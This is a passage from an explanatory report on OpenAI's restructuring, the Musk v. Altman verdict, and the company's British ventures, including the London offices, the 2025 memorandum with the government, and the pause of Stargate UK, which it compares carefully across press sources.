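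Under OpenAI's old structure, the charity was paid last, after the investors. It now owns about a quarter of the company and shares in its value from the first dollar, so it is probably better off if OpenAI is merely very successful. It is worse off if OpenAI becomes valuable on an unprecedented scale, because the old rules would have given it everything above the caps on investors' returns. The caps existed for that case, and Obsolete called their removal "an enormous loss". The charity also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much of the loss the warrant would make up.

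### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, claiming it had betrayed its founding purpose. He dropped the case in June and filed a new one in federal court that August against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. In *Elon Musk sues OpenAI, case of 'altruism versus greed'*, Parvini reported for the Associated Press that the complaint accused Altman and others of deliberately deceiving Musk by appealing to his fears about dangerous AI. Musk said, in essence, that he had given money to a charity and its leaders had turned it into a business for their own benefit. The judge dismissed some of his claims and sent others to trial.

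The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. "It is not okay to steal a charity," Musk told the jurors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026). OpenAI answered that Musk had walked away after failing to take over the whole organisation and was suing to gain power and money. The New York Times' *What Elon Musk's legal clash with Sam Altman is really about* summed up the dispute as each man calling the other greedy. Both accusations could be true, but Musk's motives as the owner of a competing AI company don't affect whether OpenAI kept its promises.

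In May 2026 the verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit went to OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late. The time limit for suing generally starts when people know, or should know, about the harm they complain of, and OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk went to court. The case reshaped neither OpenAI nor the future of AI, although Nicholls (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman*, as the trial began, that it could do both.

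A news report could therefore say that OpenAI won, but not that the court had cleared it of abandoning its mission. The verdict leaves open whether the founders made Musk an enforceable promise and whether the commercial company broke it. The attorneys general negotiated conditions for the new structure and allowed it to go ahead, but they did not rule that OpenAI had been faithful to its purpose since 2015.

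## OpenAI in Britain: company announcements and government records

In Britain, OpenAI deals mostly with ministers who want its investment, whereas in the United States two attorneys general could make it change its plans. Much of what the public knows about the company's dealings with British ministers comes from press releases.

Field's articles on OpenAI's British offices, hires and contracts are not publicly available. The closest available article is a Telegraph story about Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor. Field (2024), in *Microsoft plots new London artificial intelligence hub*, reported that Microsoft would set up an AI division in Paddington under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. His first sentence added that, less than a year earlier, Microsoft's president had described his confidence in investing in Britain as "severely shaken". Field quoted Suleyman praising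 British talent, then immediately reported the president's attack on the Competition and Markets Authority, the merger regulator. The opening does not mention safety or dependence on an American supplier. This is only one article, and Field may have covered OpenAI quite differently.

### The London offices

OpenAI (2023) announced on 28 June 2023 that its first office outside the United States would be in London. In February 2026 it said it would make London its largest research hub outside the country. According to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*, the London staff would "own key components" of OpenAI's research on its most advanced, or frontier, models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said they had already contributed to GPT-5.2 and the coding agent Codex. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called the plan a "vote of confidence".

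Two months later OpenAI took an office in King's Cross with room for 544 people, which it expects to open in 2027. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* seems inconsistent with the 2023 announcement, but the earlier premises were presumably temporary or shared. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on the lease, calls King's Cross OpenAI's first "dedicated office space" in London and gives its size as 88,500 square feet.

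The number of staff is less certain. RTÉ and Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026) both put it at around 200 in April 2026, but they covered the same announcement, so they are probably one source. The best figure OpenAI itself has published is still "over 100", from July 2025. Growth from that to around 200 in nine months is plausible.

Tech.eu reports that only about 30 of the 200 were researchers, while the others worked in engineering, sales, customer support, policy and similar jobs. London could still become OpenAI's largest research hub outside the United States if the others are small enough, but a headline about a "research hub" is misleading about what most people in the office did. The lease is the firmest part of the expansion, because OpenAI has to pay for the space whether or not it fills it, but having room for 544 people doesn't commit the company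 to hiring 344 more.

### The memorandum of July 2025

Altman and Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 21 July 2025. Such documents state shared intentions and normally create no binding duties. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has four short sections and no sums of money, deadlines or targets.

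The first section is a preamble about AI's potential and the government's wish to build "sovereign AI", meaning AI over which Britain has some control. The second covers public services and business. OpenAI and the technology department "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for using advanced models, which "may include" work in justice, defence and security, and education technology. They have to look for possible uses but don't have to adopt any.

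The memorandum's third topic is infrastructure. OpenAI will help identify "potential routes" to the government's goals for computing power, and may explore taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants to attract data centres. The memorandum doesn't oblige OpenAI to build or rent a data centre.

Under the fourth section, on security, the two sides will work together to understand and reduce the risks of AI models. They may expand OpenAI's partnership with the AI Security Institute, including by developing a programme for sharing technical information, and may explore joint safety research. The section does not specify which information OpenAI would share, or whether the institute would get it before a model's release.

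A final paragraph makes the document voluntary and "not legally binding". It leaves future purchasing decisions open, so the government can buy from OpenAI's competitors and OpenAI isn't guaranteed a contract.

The UK Government's press release for the signing, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, said that the partnership "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with the institute, but the memorandum says only that OpenAI may do so. OpenAI (2025) was more careful and described the memorandum's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". A reporter relying on the press release alone could easily have written that OpenAI had agreed to share information.

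Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the plans "nebulous and non-committal", which is fair. It also suggested that a government dependent on OpenAI's tools might favour the company in its policies. The government's freedom to switch suppliers partly answers this concern, but switching gets harder once civil servants have built their work around one product. The government was already using OpenAI's models before the memorandum, in a chatbot advising small businesses and in parts of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for the civil service. One of these tools, Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations.

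The campaign group Foxglove was worried about public data, which it thought would be very valuable to OpenAI for training future models. The memorandum neither gives OpenAI a right to such data nor rules out access, so the objection concerns what later contracts might allow. Kyle's published statement did not address this objection. He argued that Britain could not get the benefits of AI without companies like OpenAI, and that the partnership would give the country "agency" over the technology. The press release added that any use in public services would follow British standards and guidelines.

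The part about justice led to an agreement in October 2025 for the Ministry of Justice to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* announced it together with an option for customers to keep their data in Britain. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said the partnership put Britain "firmly in the driving seat". The UK Government (2025) linked the deal to its ambition of making the country "an AI maker, not just a taker", although using an American company's chatbot seems much closer to adopting AI than developing it. Storing data in Britain helps with privacy and regulation, but the department depends just as much on OpenAI for the model.

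### ChatGPT Plus for the whole country

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Altman and Kyle had discussed giving everyone in Britain access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. Two sources with direct knowledge of the meeting said the idea came up in San Francisco as part of a wider conversation. People close to the discussion said Kyle never really took it seriously, partly because it could have cost as much as £2 billion.

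The £2 billion price would have been low, at about £29 for each of some 69 million residents. A subscription cost about £20 a month, or £240 a year. If the £2 billion was for one year, it reflected either an enormous discount or an expectation that most people would never sign up.

Government records can confirm only some of this. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a date and a brief description of the purpose. An entry can show that Kyle met Altman, but it is very unlikely to mention an idea raised in conversation, so the public depends on the Guardian's sources for that. Those who said Kyle never took the plan seriously were also protecting him from looking foolish, though nothing suggests they were wrong. The government did not take the idea forward.

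Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT Plus for all* slightly exaggerated the story. It credited the Guardian and reported that ministers had thought the idea too expensive, but it described the two men as discussing "a £2 billion deal", when the Guardian had given that sum as the most the idea might cost. Its headline also referred to an "agreement (never signed)", although there does not seem to have been any agreement.

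### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced its largest British project on 16 September 2025, the day Donald Trump arrived for a state visit. The project was the British part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres. OpenAI had promised to invest $500 billion in the American part. In Britain it would work with Nvidia, the chip maker, and Nscale, a British data-centre company. The sites would include Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that was about to become part of an AI Growth Zone.

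OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, in the first quarter of 2026. It said it might increase this to 31,000 over time. "Offtake" here means taking computing capacity that someone else has built. OpenAI had therefore committed only to consider becoming Nscale's customer, not to build a data centre.

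OpenAI called the capacity "sovereign" because its models would run on computers in Britain for customers such as public services, banks and national security bodies. This is an advantage for those customers because they care which country's laws apply. But Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models are American products, and Britain would have controlled neither.

None of the £30 billion linked to the growth zone was OpenAI's money. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that the investment company Blackstone had committed £10 billion, separately from Stargate UK, and that the government forecast another £20 billion from others.

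OpenAI's own claims also shifted. In July 2025 it called Britain "a top three market" for paid subscribers and for developers using its models. Eight weeks later, in the Stargate UK announcement, it called Britain "a top five market". Both can be true, since a top three market is also in the top five, but the change was worth asking about.

### George Osborne's appointment

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, who was chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016. The Financial Times first reported the appointment, according to Capital Business' *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI* (2025). Osborne left the investment bank Evercore to run OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reported that he would be based in London, and The Independent reported that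 he would work on extending Stargate outside the United States. Chris Lehane, by then OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called the appointment "win-win-win" for governments, companies and democratic AI.

Osborne is presumably valuable to OpenAI because he knows how governments make spending decisions and whom to call. Britain restricts the jobs former ministers can take for two years, a period that had long since ended for him. His job covers many countries, so he is more than OpenAI's lobbyist in Westminster. Still, he joined when the British government badly wanted American technology investment. Capital Business notes that talks on the wider US-UK technology deal announced during Trump's visit had reportedly stalled.

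### The pause

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, nine days after the end of the quarter in which it had hoped to take its first chips. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) gave the company's reason in the headline, but its first sentence attributed the pause to OpenAI cutting its spending plans before an expected stock market listing.

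The two explanations are compatible, because a company looking for savings will start with its least attractive projects, and expensive electricity makes a data centre less attractive. The regulatory reason is weaker. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* took it to refer particularly to copyright, where the main dispute is whether AI companies may train models on other people's work without permission. OpenAI had presented Stargate UK mainly as a place to run finished models, so rules about training should have mattered less. Power was also already expensive in Britain, and the copyright dispute was well under way, when OpenAI announced the project, so these were probably not the only reasons.

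Quinn, of the Scottish technology site DIGIT, reported that the technology department had told Politico it was still working with OpenAI and other companies on computing capacity. The department did not dispute OpenAI's reasons and said it was focused on creating "the right conditions for investment", but it named no specific measure on energy prices or regulation. In a UK Parliament transcript, an MP opening a committee session said OpenAI had "shelved" the project over energy costs and regulation, but this reflects what MPs had heard and is not independent evidence of the cause. OpenAI announced its King's Cross office four days after the pause, which suggests it had lost interest in British data centres more than in Britain as a whole. The Decoder reported that talks with Nscale were continuing.

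If Field wrote a news report on the pause, it is not publicly available. The Telegraph's leading article about it gives the paper's view, not his.

The most damaging evidence about the project came from the Guardian in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported the Guardian's finding for the technology news site The Next Web. The headline is more certain than the article's summary, which says OpenAI "apparently" failed to visit. According to a longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), documents released under freedom of information law showed no meeting between the local authorities in North Tyneside and either OpenAI or Nscale. Only Nvidia had contacted the regional authority, in February 2026, five months after the announcement.

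Someone from OpenAI could have visited Cobalt Park without telling the council, so the lack of meetings doesn't prove that nobody went. But when the Guardian asked whether anyone had, OpenAI repeated its April statement and did not confirm a visit. Nscale said one of its executives had been to North Tyneside, but didn't say whether he had met officials there.

Unnamed sources told the Guardian that the government hurried OpenAI and Nscale into the project because it needed a big announcement for Trump's visit. One said that ministers practically forced Nscale to take part and that Altman ended up with the blame. Someone close to either company would have good reason to say this, but the dates, the lack of local meetings and the wording of the original announcement, in which OpenAI promised little, all fit the sources' account.

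By early December 2026 there was still no sign that OpenAI had restarted Stargate UK. In October, Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of a separate Nscale project, a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) called this a blow to the country's AI ambitions. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reported that the site would not get power from the grid until the 2030s, though Nscale says it remains committed to building there. The delay gives some support to OpenAI's complaint about energy, although that complaint was about price rather than getting a grid connection.
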